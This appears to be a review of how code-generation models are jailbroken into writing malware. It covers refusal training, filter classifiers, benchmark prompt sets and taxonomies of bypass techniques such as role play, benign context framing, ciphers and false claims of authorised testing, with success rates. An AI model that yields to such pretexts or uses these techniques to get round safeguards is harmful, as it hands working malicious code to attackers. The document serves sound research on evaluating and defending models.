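# Jailbreaking code-generation models: kinds of bypass strategy and how resistance differs between models

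## What it means to jailbreak a code model

A code model is a language model that people use to write or edit software. Some are specialised for programming, and others are general-purpose models, such as Claude or GPT, that also program well. Developers train most of them to refuse requests for malicious software (malware), such as spyware, programs that steal passwords, and ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to do something its safety training or filters are meant to prevent.

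Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how easily this happens. Their figures vary widely between models and between studies, partly because studies use the same terms for different measurements.

### Where a refusal comes from

Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests only after it has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. That first stage leaves it with no particular tendency to refuse requests for malware. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training, which has two stages. In the first, engineers give a model a risky request together with the written policy that covers it, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model filters out answers that break the policy. The engineers then train on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests,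 so that the model learns to reason from the policy without being shown it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a scoring model rates the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For o3, an earlier OpenAI model, an answer to a safety prompt scored well if it refused a malicious request or complied with a non-malicious one.

Whether a model refuses can depend heavily on how a request reads. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same technical figures about setting off fireworks material. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the wording was slightly blunter. Many jailbreaks exploit this by presenting the same request differently.

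For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the training reward to the product of a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1 (*r = h × s*). To illustrate with invented numbers, a working piece of malware may be very helpful to the person who asked for it (*h* = 0.9), but with *s* = 0 its reward is 0. A curt refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. An answer that covers the general idea, withholds the operational detail and suggests a legitimate alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6. Training therefore favours the partial answer, which OpenAI calls a safe completion, although the policy still requires a refusal when the user states a clear intent to do harm. Partial answers make refusals harder to count, because the judge (the person, program or language model that decides whether a response was a refusal) has to classify a high-level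 sketch with no code as either a refusal or not.

Many developers place filters around the trained model. These are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that sort text into harmful and harmless and can stop a response. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used two, one checking the user's prompt and the other checking the model's output as it appeared. The output classifier could miss text that is harmful only in light of the question it answers, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), built a classifier that reads the output together with the prompt. It needed about 50% more compute than the old pair, so they added a lighter classifier in front to screen every exchange and pass on only the suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version. In their final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple statistical readout of the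 model's activations, which are numbers it already computes as it writes. Cunningham and colleagues built and attacked these systems using questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their success figures do not carry over to malware. The two-stage architecture does seem to carry over, since SC Media reported in June 2026 that the cybersecurity filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also screens the model's activations first and then uses a classifier.

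How well a model resists jailbreaks depends on the filters around it as well as the model itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. A jailbreak that fails on one might well succeed on the other. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request that the filter blocks goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the user may still get an answer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection of misuse after the fact. OpenAI also applies a stricter boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk, so two people can send the same prompt to the same product and get different treatment. Anyone can download the parameters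 of an open-weight model, and a person running one at home faces only its safety training.

### Refusal rate and attack success rate

A direct request, which states its malicious purpose with no jailbreak added, is the baseline against which jailbreaks are compared. The refusal rate is the share of malicious requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the malicious output, as each study defines it.

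Suppose a tester sends a model 100 direct requests for malware and it declines 80, a refusal rate of 80%. The tester then applies a jailbreak to the same 100 requests, and the model declines only 35. Of the other 65 responses, 40 contain the requested program, and 25 contain a harmless stub, a broken fragment or something off-topic. Under the jailbreak, the refusal rate is 35% and the attack success rate is 40%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% would overstate the attack's success as 65%, because it would count the 25 responses that don't contain the requested program.

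Real results show the same gap. JAWS-Bench tests code agents, which are code models that run in a loop with tools for reading files, writing files and running programs. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026), a review of the field, reports that in one part of the benchmark, agents accepted 61% of the attacks on average, but only 27% ran from start to finish. Either number could be reported as the attack success rate.

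Neither rate measures how much a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a class of harmful behaviours. A universal jailbreak that works occasionally may matter more than a narrow one that works every time.

### Refusal, insecure code and prompt injection

Work on the "code security" of language models covers at least three problems, which are often confused but differ in who the attacker is. In the first, the attacker is the user, who asks the model to write malware. In the second, the model writes code with security holes for an honest user who wanted, say, a login page. There need be no attacker when the code is written, but someone may exploit the holes later. The third is prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in a file, and the model follows them when it opens the file while working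 for an honest user, who is the victim. Jailbreaking, as this report discusses it, concerns the first problem.

Researchers measure refusal by sending malicious prompts and checking whether the model declines, and they measure insecure code by giving the model ordinary programming tasks and auditing the code it returns. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Young and Moody found that a substantial fraction of the benchmarks billed as "code security" measure the safety of code written for honest users, and excluded those benchmarks from their review.

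Jailbreaking is harder to separate from prompt injection. The same review seems inconsistent here, because it leaves out CIBER, a benchmark that tests agents against prompt injection, but keeps the prompt-injection tests in the second release of CyberSecEval, a family of benchmarks from Meta. A figure from the CyberSecEval family could therefore concern any of the three problems, depending on which test produced it.

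### Why code is a special case

A code model that complies with a harmful request can produce a program that runs, whereas a chat model produces text that somebody still has to put to use. Young and Moody (2026) conclude from this difference, in *Code as a Weapon*, that code models should clear a higher bar for refusal than general chat assistants. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how often the code runs. Much of the malicious code that models produce does not run, as the JAWS-Bench figures show, and how often it does depends on how capable the model is. The case for a higher bar therefore gets stronger as models get better at programming.

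A request for working code and a request for an explanation are different things to test. Asking for a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, is a request for code, while asking how keyloggers work is a request for knowledge that may be in any security textbook. Models do not refuse the two equally often, so a refusal rate over a mixture of both is hard to interpret. Young and Moody sorted 6,675 prompts from eight published collections by the majority label of five language models, which gave 4,748 requests for code and 1,923 for knowledge. The models agreed substantially (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.767, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). An earlier and smaller sorting, *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026), used a largely different panel of judges, and the two panels gave the same label to 94% of the 3,133 prompts they had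 in common. The distinction is therefore reasonably stable, at least among language models, but neither figure shows that human experts would classify the prompts the same way.

The harder difficulty is dual use: the same code may serve a defender or an attacker. A routine that encrypts every file in a folder is the heart of ransomware and also an ordinary part of backup software. Security professionals break into systems for a living, with the owner's permission, and they need the tools that burglars need. Anthropic, explaining what Fable 5's filters block, goes as far as to call all security capabilities dual use, and sorts them into four groups by how the benefit divides between attackers and defenders:

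| Group | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Developing or debugging malware, evading detection, stealing data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until better controls on access exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction as a precaution |
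| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques in the top row, but it prohibits them anyway because they appear so often in real attacks. In the high-risk group, legitimate and harmful uses differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Neither fact is in the code, and anyone can claim both in a prompt. The boundaries also change between releases. Fable 5 was meant to block the discovery of software flaws that other widely available models could not find, but according to Anthropic's system card for its successor, Fable 5.1, the filters will allow all users to search source code for flaws.

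If intent is not in the code, a model has to infer it from the wording of the request, which is easy to change. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests this with benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each task that differ only in purpose. Models that looked safe on average behaved inconsistently across versions of the same task, and some switched between helping and declining after a minor paraphrase. People also find intent difficult to judge. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is partly subjective, citing a request to exploit a memory bug, and say that their automated classifier sometimes labelled arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Under these conditions, a developer who wants to miss fewer attacks has to accept more false refusals, where the system declines a legitimate request because it resembles a malicious one.

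### From AdvBench to thirteen prompt sets

Researchers usually measure refusal with a prompt set, a published collection of test requests. The oldest one still in wide use is AdvBench, released in July 2023. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) created it to test the automatic method for finding jailbreaks that they presented in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its main part is 500 harmful instructions on general themes, including cybercrime. An attack counted as successful if the model made a reasonable attempt to comply, which is a much looser standard than producing a program that runs.

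Direct requests from AdvBench succeeded 8.0% of the time against GPT-4, 1.8% against GPT-3.5, and never against the two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2. Under the most effective version of the attack, success rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only to 2.1% for Claude 2. Young and Moody summarise this as success above 80% on the models the attack transferred to, but among the commercial models, that is true only of GPT-3.5. These results are out of date, since developers have replaced all of those models several times. AdvBench also isn't primarily a code test, since by Young and Moody's count only 129 of the 520 instructions in the copies in circulation ask for executable code.

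Meta's CyberSecEval followed in December 2023 with 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks, and expanded in two more releases by August 2024. Two teams with members in common also released prompt sets in 2024. One presented MCGTest, 406 prompts drawn largely from real malicious code on GitHub, as the first prompt set designed for malicious code generation. The other presented *RMCBench*, 473 prompts, as the first benchmark of models' resistance to generating malicious code. *RMCBench* also divided tasks into two types, a division that later work kept. In text-to-code tasks the model writes a program from a description, and in code-to-code tasks it completes or translates existing malicious code. RedCode extended the testing to agents. Only about ten of the 100 items in JailbreakBench, a general collection from 2024, are relevant.

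Seven of the thirteen sets in Young and Moody's review date from 2025, and most of them make the malicious purpose less obvious. CySecBench is the largest, with 12,662 prompts generated by language models. MalwareBench applies eleven jailbreak methods to each of 320 requests. MOCHA spreads a malicious goal over several turns of conversation, and ASTRA gives its requests a plausible professional pretext. CIRCLE contains requests for hosted tools that run code to exhaust their own computing resources, and half of these requests are worded to sound innocent. The prompts in Scam2Prompt never state a malicious purpose, and JAWS-Bench, from October 2025, gives an agent a partly written malicious project to finish.

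Young and Moody counted thirteen under their review's rules, from a search that ended on 6 May 2026. They included ASTRA only because its lead author emailed them after the search ended, so they may well have missed others.

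## How bypass strategies have been classified

Researchers have classified jailbreaks in four main ways: by why a model's safety training failed, what the prompt does to get past that training, how someone produced the prompt, and what form a test should take. Only the classification by form of test deals specifically with malicious code. The others concern language models in general.

These classifications can be compared using one example, in which a user asks a code model for spyware and falsely claims that it is for an authorised security test.

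### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why a model that has learned to refuse can still comply. One, which they called competing objectives, is that developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a user might tell the model to open its reply with a cheerful agreement. That instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it, and after writing the agreement it is very unlikely to continue with a refusal.

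The other reason is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, it may be able to read a harmful request in a cipher or a rare language without having learned to refuse it.

Wei and colleagues tested the idea by building jailbreaks based on it. They took 32 harmful requests from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run on their own models, tried about 30 methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and labelled the replies by hand. They counted an attack as successful if the reply was on topic, whatever its quality. When sent without a jailbreak, 3% of the requests succeeded on GPT-4 and none on Claude.

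The controls are the best evidence for competing objectives. GPT-4 answered seven of the 32 requests when it had to begin with an agreeable phrase, but only two when it had to begin with a plain greeting. It answered eight when the prompt ruled out the usual language of refusal, and none when the prompt reversed those instructions to invite an apology. These numbers are small, but the two prompts in each comparison had much the same form, so the difference in results seems to come from their content.

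Mismatched-generalisation attacks that put requests in a standard text encoding succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, was not meaningfully safer, since 91% of its replies were unclear, mostly because it could not decode the requests.

Combining several simple attacks worked best. The strongest combination succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. It did about as well (93% and 87%) on another 317 requests that Wei and colleagues had not seen when designing the attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other strategies still worked. It also refused a harmless question in the same role-play format, so it had probably learned to recognise the format more than the harm.

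Wei and colleagues therefore argued that larger models and more data would not solve either problem. Competing objectives come from what developers reward. GPT-4's training rewarded the model for staying close to what it had learned from ordinary text, even while it was learning to be safe. OpenAI's later reward for GPT-5 removes one version of this trade-off, because a fully unsafe answer gets no reward for being helpful. That only works if the scoring model detects that the answer is unsafe, and a good pretext might fool it too.

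Mismatched generalisation may get worse with scale, since safety training has to cover each new ability. Wei and colleagues therefore called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode a cipher can't flag a request written in it. Filters that use the model's own activations, like the ones Cunningham and colleagues built, may come closer to parity because they can draw on the model's interpretation of a request.

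The success rates are only of historical interest now, but the two causes are still in use. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, kept both and added a third, lack of robustness. They picture a model's training as overlapping regions of text:

- Competing objectives arise where a response is both helpful and harmful.
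- Mismatched generalisation arises where the model has learned from ordinary text but the safety examples don't reach.
- Lack of robustness arises where safety examples exist but are too sparse. A typo, a paraphrase or a string of meaningless characters can then tip the model from refusing to complying. The computer-generated suffixes that Zou and colleagues used on AdvBench belong here.

Mismatched generalisation and robustness are hard to tell apart in practice. Wei and colleagues count swapping a sensitive word for a synonym as mismatched generalisation, while Peláez-González and colleagues count synonyms under robustness. Deciding which applies to a given model would require knowing whether its safety data had no examples of such substitutions or only a few, and developers of closed models don't publish that data. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that, for the same reason, they could confirm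 their hypotheses only indirectly.

Peláez-González and colleagues add a fourth class, mixed attacks, for attacks that exploit more than one weakness. They list ten for text models, including the attacks in *Jailbroken*, and two of the ten exploit all three weaknesses. They call mixed attacks the most persistent threat, because a defence against one weakness leaves the others open. They base this conclusion on a literature review, though it fits what Wei and colleagues measured.

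### Seven families of mechanism

A reader can often tell what a suspicious prompt is meant to do, but not which part of the model's training failed. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sorted jailbreaks by this purpose into seven families, each containing more specific techniques. They drew the families from earlier taxonomies and refined them using attacks they collected themselves.

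To collect the attacks, they gave 48 participants from a master's course at Sapienza University of Rome two hours each to break Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. There were nine tasks, such as eliciting biased statements, getting harmful information and extracting a secret word from the model's instructions. None involved malware. The students produced 1,364 conversations, mostly in Italian, of which 185 succeeded (13.6%). Giarrusso and colleagues then labelled every conversation with the techniques in it:

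| Family | What the prompt does | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and fictional scenarios | Gives the model a role, or sets the request in a story, game or research project | 696 | 15.1% |
| Goal conflict | Adds an instruction or aim that pulls against refusing | 624 | 11.9% |
| Cognitive overload | Surrounds the request with distractions, turns it into a puzzle or splits it up | 289 | 13.1% |
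| Persuasion | Uses argument, authority, emotion, urgency or threats | 250 | 14.4% |
| Data poisoning | Fills the conversation with bad examples, false premises or gradual escalation | 198 | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | Changes spelling, language or format to hide the harmful words | 139 | 9.4% |
| Privilege escalation | Claims special rights for the user or an unrestricted mode for the model | 100 | 11.0% |
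| Automatic attacks (outside the families) | Uses triggers that earlier researchers found by computer search | 51 | 23.5% |
| No technique | Makes a direct request | 110 | 6.4% |

Here, "data poisoning" means that the attacker corrupts only the conversation, without changing the model, although the term usually refers to corrupting a model's training data.

The table does not reliably rank the families. Most conversations used several techniques, so the counts add up to far more than 1,364, and a family gets credit for successes that may owe more to another. The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. One of them, getting the model to break an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48%, which would raise the success rate of any family that students used on it. The numbers are also small. Even the highest and lowest of the seven families, with 34 successes in 198 conversations and 13 in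 139, differ by barely enough to suggest more than chance.

Success rates also differ more between techniques within a family than between the families themselves. Goal conflict succeeded 11.9% of the time overall, but one of its techniques, dictating how the model's answer must begin, succeeded in 31.1% of the conversations that combined it with other techniques. Gradual escalation, a form of data poisoning, succeeded in 12 of the 36 conversations that used it alone.

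The technique most relevant to the spyware example is what Giarrusso and colleagues call benign context framing, in which the user presents a harmful request as part of something respectable, such as academic research or a controlled experiment. It was the technique students most often used alone, and the only one used in at least one successful attempt on each of the nine tasks. This suggests that it is versatile, at least against a small model.

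Other recent lists classify mechanisms differently, sometimes because they serve a different purpose. *BELLS-O* (2026) tests supervisors, which are systems that monitor a model's traffic for misuse. It leaves out prompts optimized by automated search against one target model, because it is meant to test whether a supervisor can detect jailbreaks in general. *JailBound* (2026) has a separate class for requests rewritten as program code or structured data, on the grounds that safeguards are often weaker in programming contexts. That class doesn't fit code models well, because program code is their normal input.

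Researchers also disagree on how to classify a prompt that fits more than one category. Giarrusso and colleagues attach every label that applies. *JailBound* has a class for hybrids, like the mixed attacks of Peláez-González and colleagues. *SoK* (2026) sorts attacks into seven types and classifies each by its dominant mechanism. Multiple labels preserve the most information, which seems worth keeping because combined techniques have often outperformed single ones. But the families then overlap, so researchers cannot cleanly add up their counts or compare their success rates.

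### Whether the families help with detection

Giarrusso and colleagues also tested whether their taxonomy could help a model detect jailbreak attempts. They took the 91 successful jailbreak conversations in which a user sought biased, private, harmful or false content, and asked GPT-5 to judge from the user's messages whether each was a jailbreak attempt. GPT-5 detected 60 of them (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. With the taxonomy, it detected 13 that it had previously missed, but missed two that it had previously detected. It missed 18 both times.

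That is a real improvement on these conversations, but all 91 were jailbreaks, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Without ordinary conversations in the test, we can't tell whether a long list of tricks helped GPT-5 recognize jailbreaks or just made it more likely to flag any conversation. Giarrusso and colleagues consider missed attacks more serious than false alarms, which only block harmless prompts. But false alarms are a significant problem for a code model with many users in security work.

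In a second experiment, GPT-5 had to name the techniques in each conversation. Its average recall, the share of the correct labels that it found, rose from 0.22 without the taxonomy to 0.26 with it for the seven families, and from 0.14 to 0.20 for the more specific techniques. Even with the taxonomy, GPT-5 missed about three quarters of the families that the human annotators had marked. It was much better at detecting that something was wrong than at naming the techniques, at least in the annotators' terms.

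The evidence that a list of mechanisms helps a detector is encouraging but limited. It comes from 91 conversations with one small model, and none of them included a request for malicious code.

### How somebody produced the prompt

A third group of researchers sorts jailbreaks by how they are created. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) first divides attacks by how much access the attacker has to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's internal values or retrain it. Zou and colleagues' suffixes came from a white-box method. Retraining produces no special prompt, so it isn't a jailbreak in the usual sense.

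In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send prompts and read the replies. Yi and colleagues distinguish three kinds:

- Template completion places the request in a ready-made frame, such as a fictional scenario, a series of examples or a piece of program code.
- Prompt rewriting changes the request itself, for instance into a cipher or a language that is rare in the training data. It also includes automated methods that make many small variations and keep the ones that work.
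- Generation by a language model leaves the writing to a second model, which may revise its prompt each time the target refuses.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to research on malicious code in *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, using its three kinds to choose the eleven methods in MalwareBench. Six methods use rewriting, three use templates and two use generation by a language model, so 1,920 of the 3,520 prompts are rewritten ones. An average over all of MalwareBench therefore depends more on how a model responds to altered wording than to a persuasive story.

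The three kinds overlap a good deal. One of the six rewriting methods in MalwareBench comes from a study in which a language model rephrased the harmful request in milder terms, so it could as easily count as generation. Yi and colleagues classify persuasion as generation because the researchers who studied it trained a model to write persuasive prompts, but the same prompt written by hand would belong to another kind. Yi and colleagues also note that attackers increasingly use language models to build templates and to make the small variations that automated rewriting needs.

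Prompts are hard to classify by how they were produced because the text may not show it. A developer reading logs often can't tell whether a person or a model wrote a message.

Still, how people produce prompts affects how easily defences catch them. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, ran 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions, and then repeated attacks with eight defences in place. They used six classes:

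- human-written prompts collected from the internet
- obfuscation
- automated variation, usually starting from known jailbreaks
- revision in response to feedback
- prompts from a specially trained attacking model
- changes to the settings that control how the target generates text

One automated variation method succeeded 87% of the time on average with no defence, but a single filter cut its success rate to zero. Two methods in which a model revises its prompt after feedback still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight defences switched on.

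Chu and colleagues attribute this to differences in variety. Prompts derived from the same few seeds resemble each other, so a filter that detects one will probably detect the rest, whereas prompts created from scratch for each question are more varied and read more naturally. The explanation is plausible and not specific to chat. But their questions covered 16 kinds of policy violation, and the newest of the nine models was DeepSeek-V3, so the effects may be much larger or smaller for current code models.

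Some researchers still classify bypass strategies by how they are produced. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) divides attacks on language models into six types, including template attacks, attacks by another language model and fine-tuning.

### What form the test takes

Young and Moody had a different problem. They wanted to compare thirteen sets of prompts for malicious code, and needed a way to describe what each one actually tests. Their review uses three properties:

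- The input may be a request in words, existing code, a conversation, a task for an agent, or a task for a hosted interpreter (a tool that runs the code that the model writes).
- The exchange may consist of one turn, several turns, or the whole sequence of steps that an agent takes.
- The request may state its malicious purpose, disguise it with a jailbreak, or never state it. Young and Moody put requests that split the purpose into harmless-looking parts in the last group.

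The first two properties are not independent, because conversations and agents appear in both. Merging them gives a simpler grid, with each prompt set placed where Young and Moody's descriptions put it:

| Form of the test | Purpose stated | Purpose disguised | Purpose divided or never stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request in words | AdvBench, CyberSecEval (first release), RMCBench, MCGTest | JailbreakBench, CySecBench, MalwareBench, CyberSecEval (second release), ASTRA | Scam2Prompt |
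| One request with existing code | RMCBench | None | None |
| Conversation of several turns | None | None | MOCHA |
| Hosted interpreter | CIRCLE | None | CIRCLE |
| Agent | RedCode | JAWS-Bench | None |

The grid separates the prompt sets slightly more neatly than their contents justify. For example, Young and Moody say that only CIRCLE tests interpreters, but their own catalogue lists 500 prompts for abusing an interpreter in the second release of CyberSecEval.

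They single out one empty cell, multi-turn conversations with a disguised purpose, as the best target for new work. MOCHA has 3,601 multi-turn prompts and 5,430 prompts with a jailbreak added, but no set combines the two. This gap is odd, because someone who has invented a cover story will presumably stick to it when the model asks a question or offers only part of what they wanted. The conversations that Giarrusso and colleagues collected have several turns and plenty of disguise, but they don't fill the gap because they include no malware tasks.

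Other cells are empty too. No prompt set gives an agent a task whose malicious purpose is split up or left unstated, although a long series of innocent-looking steps would be most natural with agents. Among the sets that don't test agents, none disguises a malicious request to complete or change existing code. Prompt sets released since the review may have filled some of these gaps.

The ASTRA prompts in the middle column present malicious requests as part of a penetration test, a compliance audit or security research, without using ciphers, invented characters or strange strings of text. Young and Moody call these "plausible-authority" pretexts and regard them as different in kind from the jailbreaks in the other four sets in that cell.

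A plausible-authority prompt looks like ordinary work, unlike role play or a cipher. In role play, the user asks the model to go along with something both know is fiction, and a filter can detect a cipher even if it can't read it. A claim to be a security tester is often true, and the model usually can't check it. ASTRA includes a note with each of its 1,995 prompts explaining the harmful purpose, which no other prompt set in the review does. These notes are useful because the purpose may not be obvious from the request.

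### The same request in all four

The user who wants spyware for an "authorised" test is making a plausible-authority request, which is easier to place in some of the four classifications than in others.

Classified by cause, a harmful request presented as research or education seems to be a case of competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) puts phrases such as "for research" under that heading because they strengthen the objective of helpfulness relative to safety. Peláez-González and colleagues similarly give the example of a harmful request presented as an educational enquiry.

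This answer doesn't fit every case, though. If a developer's policy allows the work for authorised testers, and the model accepts a user's false claim to be one, then its objectives don't conflict. It has applied the policy correctly to a false statement, which neither of Wei and colleagues' two causes describes very well. If the policy prohibits spyware whatever reason the user gives, as Anthropic's does for malware development on Fable 5, then complying is a failure of training, and competing objectives is a reasonable account of it. So the cause depends partly on what the developer was trying to achieve.

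Classified by mechanism, the request could belong to three of Giarrusso and colleagues' families. If the user describes a testing project, that is benign context framing, which they class under impersonation and fictional scenarios. An appeal to the client's permission or to professional standards would be persuasion by authority. If the user claims to be the system's administrator, privilege escalation may also apply. A single message could do all three, but under the rule in *SoK* an annotator would have to pick one dominant mechanism, and two careful annotators might pick differently. The papers also classify authority differently. *BELLS-O* groups its "Authority & Obedience" technique with role play as psychological manipulation, while *JailBound* puts authority under persuasion and deception.

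Classifying a prompt that uses a cover story by how it was produced requires more information, because the user may have put the request into a template from a forum, reworded it by hand or had another model write the cover story.

Its form is a single request in words with a disguised purpose, which puts it in the same cell as ASTRA. Even this depends on the wording, because if the user only describes what the program should do and never calls it spyware, the request starts to look like one whose purpose is unstated.

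The classifications agree that nothing in the request is hard to read. It doesn't use obfuscation, and mismatched generalisation is an unlikely explanation, since requests from security testers are not unusual. A defence that looks for strange text will therefore miss such a request.

Sorting bypass strategies by cause is the most useful classification for explaining why they work. It explains why training a model against role play leaves it open to ciphers, and why a more capable model can be easier to attack in some ways. But three or four causes are too few to guide the design of a detector, and outsiders can seldom confirm which cause was responsible.

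Classifying strategies by mechanism suits detection best, because a person or a classifier can look for signs of each mechanism in the text. It helps least with plausible authority, where the sign is a claim of authorisation. Honest testers make that claim too, so a detector would need evidence from outside the prompt, such as who holds the account. Classifying strategies by how they are produced is more useful for estimating how much effort an attack takes and how well a filter will hold up against many variants of it.

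Young and Moody's grid is the best of the four for designing tests, because it was the only one that showed the gaps in the existing prompt sets. Its weakness is the "disguised" column, which puts MalwareBench and ASTRA in the same cell even though MalwareBench mostly alters wording and ASTRA uses professional pretexts. A model could resist nearly all the prompts in one and very few in the other. Test designers would do better to choose the cell first and then label each prompt in it by mechanism, so that they can read the results for ciphers and cover stories separately.

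## Plain requests and requests built on existing code

*RMCBench* is the only prompt set in Young and Moody's grid that tests single requests both in words (text-to-code) and with existing code (code-to-code). In 2024, Jiachi Chen and colleagues tried it on 11 models, which on average refused 28.71% of all requests, 40.36% of the text-to-code requests and only 11.52% of the code-to-code ones. The models are now old, and most were small for their time, so the rates are mainly useful as a historical baseline. The gap between the two kinds of task may matter more, since programmers often use code models to complete or change code they already have.

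### Building the 473 prompts

Chen and colleagues collected 392 popular GitHub repositories related to malicious code. ChatGPT-3.5 summarised what the code did, and two of the researchers checked and edited the summaries. They used these to write text-to-code requests at three levels:

- Level 1 (80 requests) is openly malicious, with at least one of 83 telltale words such as "virus" or "attack".
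- Level 2 (102 requests) describes what the program should do without using any of those words.
- Level 3 (100 requests) puts Level 2 requests into jailbreak templates from a public website.

The code-to-code tasks use 91 malicious programs, each complete in a single file. Each of the 91 translation prompts contains a whole program, which the model has to rewrite in another programming language. In 80 of the 100 completion prompts, a piece of the program is missing (3.8 lines on average), and a comment describes what the missing code did. The other 20 give only the opening of a function and a description.

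The 473 prompts cover 11 categories: viruses, worms, Trojan horses, spyware, adware, ransomware, rootkits (which hide an intruder's presence), phishing, exploitation of software flaws, network attacks and everything else. Young and Moody classified all of them as requests for code, so the refusal rates don't include requests for knowledge.

GPT-4 classified the 5,203 responses as refusals, malicious answers or unclear. Chen and colleagues checked 269 of these labels by hand. GPT-4 had identified all 60 real refusals and wrongly labelled five other responses as refusals, so the refusal rates are fairly dependable. But it labelled 27 of the 38 unclear responses, some of them meaningless fragments of code, as malicious answers. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 96.2%, although its own counts show that GPT-4's labels matched the researchers' in 237 of the 269 cases, or 88%.

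### Results by level, model and category

The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused:

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Completion | Translation | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 89 | 70 | 52 | 28 | 10 | 49 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 81 | 44 | 76 | 14 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76 | 28 | 69 | 35 | 13 | 44 |
| Mpt-7B | 75 | 36 | 28 | 38 | 29 | 40 |
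| Llama-2-7B | 83 | 43 | 47 | 23 | 1 | 38 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 75 | 35 | 56 | 13 | 4 | 36 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 79 | 19 | 55 | 7 | 1 | 31 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 70 | 23 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 18 |
| Zephyr-7B | 24 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 11 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Tulu-2-13B | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 61 | 28 | 36 | 15 | 7 | 29 |

All 11 models refused less often at Level 2 than at Level 1, and the average refusal rate fell by more than half. Chen and colleagues sorted requests by whether they contained a telltale word and did not pair them across levels, so the subjects may differ too. But because refusals fell for every model, the wording is probably the main reason.

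On average, the jailbreak templates at Level 3 increased refusals. Six of the 11 models refused more often with a template than without one, including ChatGPT-4, whose refusal rate rose from 35% to 56%. ChatGPT-3.5's rate fell from 23% to 4%, and Chen and colleagues note that most of the templates were written for that model. The templates came from a well-known public website, so other developers may have trained their models to recognise them, as Anthropic apparently trained Claude to recognise role play before Wei and colleagues tested it.

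Newer models show much the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, ran the prompts on five models, including GPT-5, through commercial services. On average, requests succeeded 22% of the time without a template and 19% with one. Old public templates are therefore a poor measure of how a model would handle a new jailbreak. *RMCBench* also can't show which templates work best, because its 100 Level 3 prompts are a random sample from 7,956 combinations of request and template.

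ChatGPT-4 came only sixth, refusing 35.73% of all the prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family resist better, but they base this on a small sample, the Llama 2 models and two ChatGPT models. They also suggest that extra training on code may weaken resistance, since CodeLlama-13B refused less than Llama-2-13B. But DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the other code-specialised model, came second overall. Each developer's approach to safety training probably matters more than size or specialisation.

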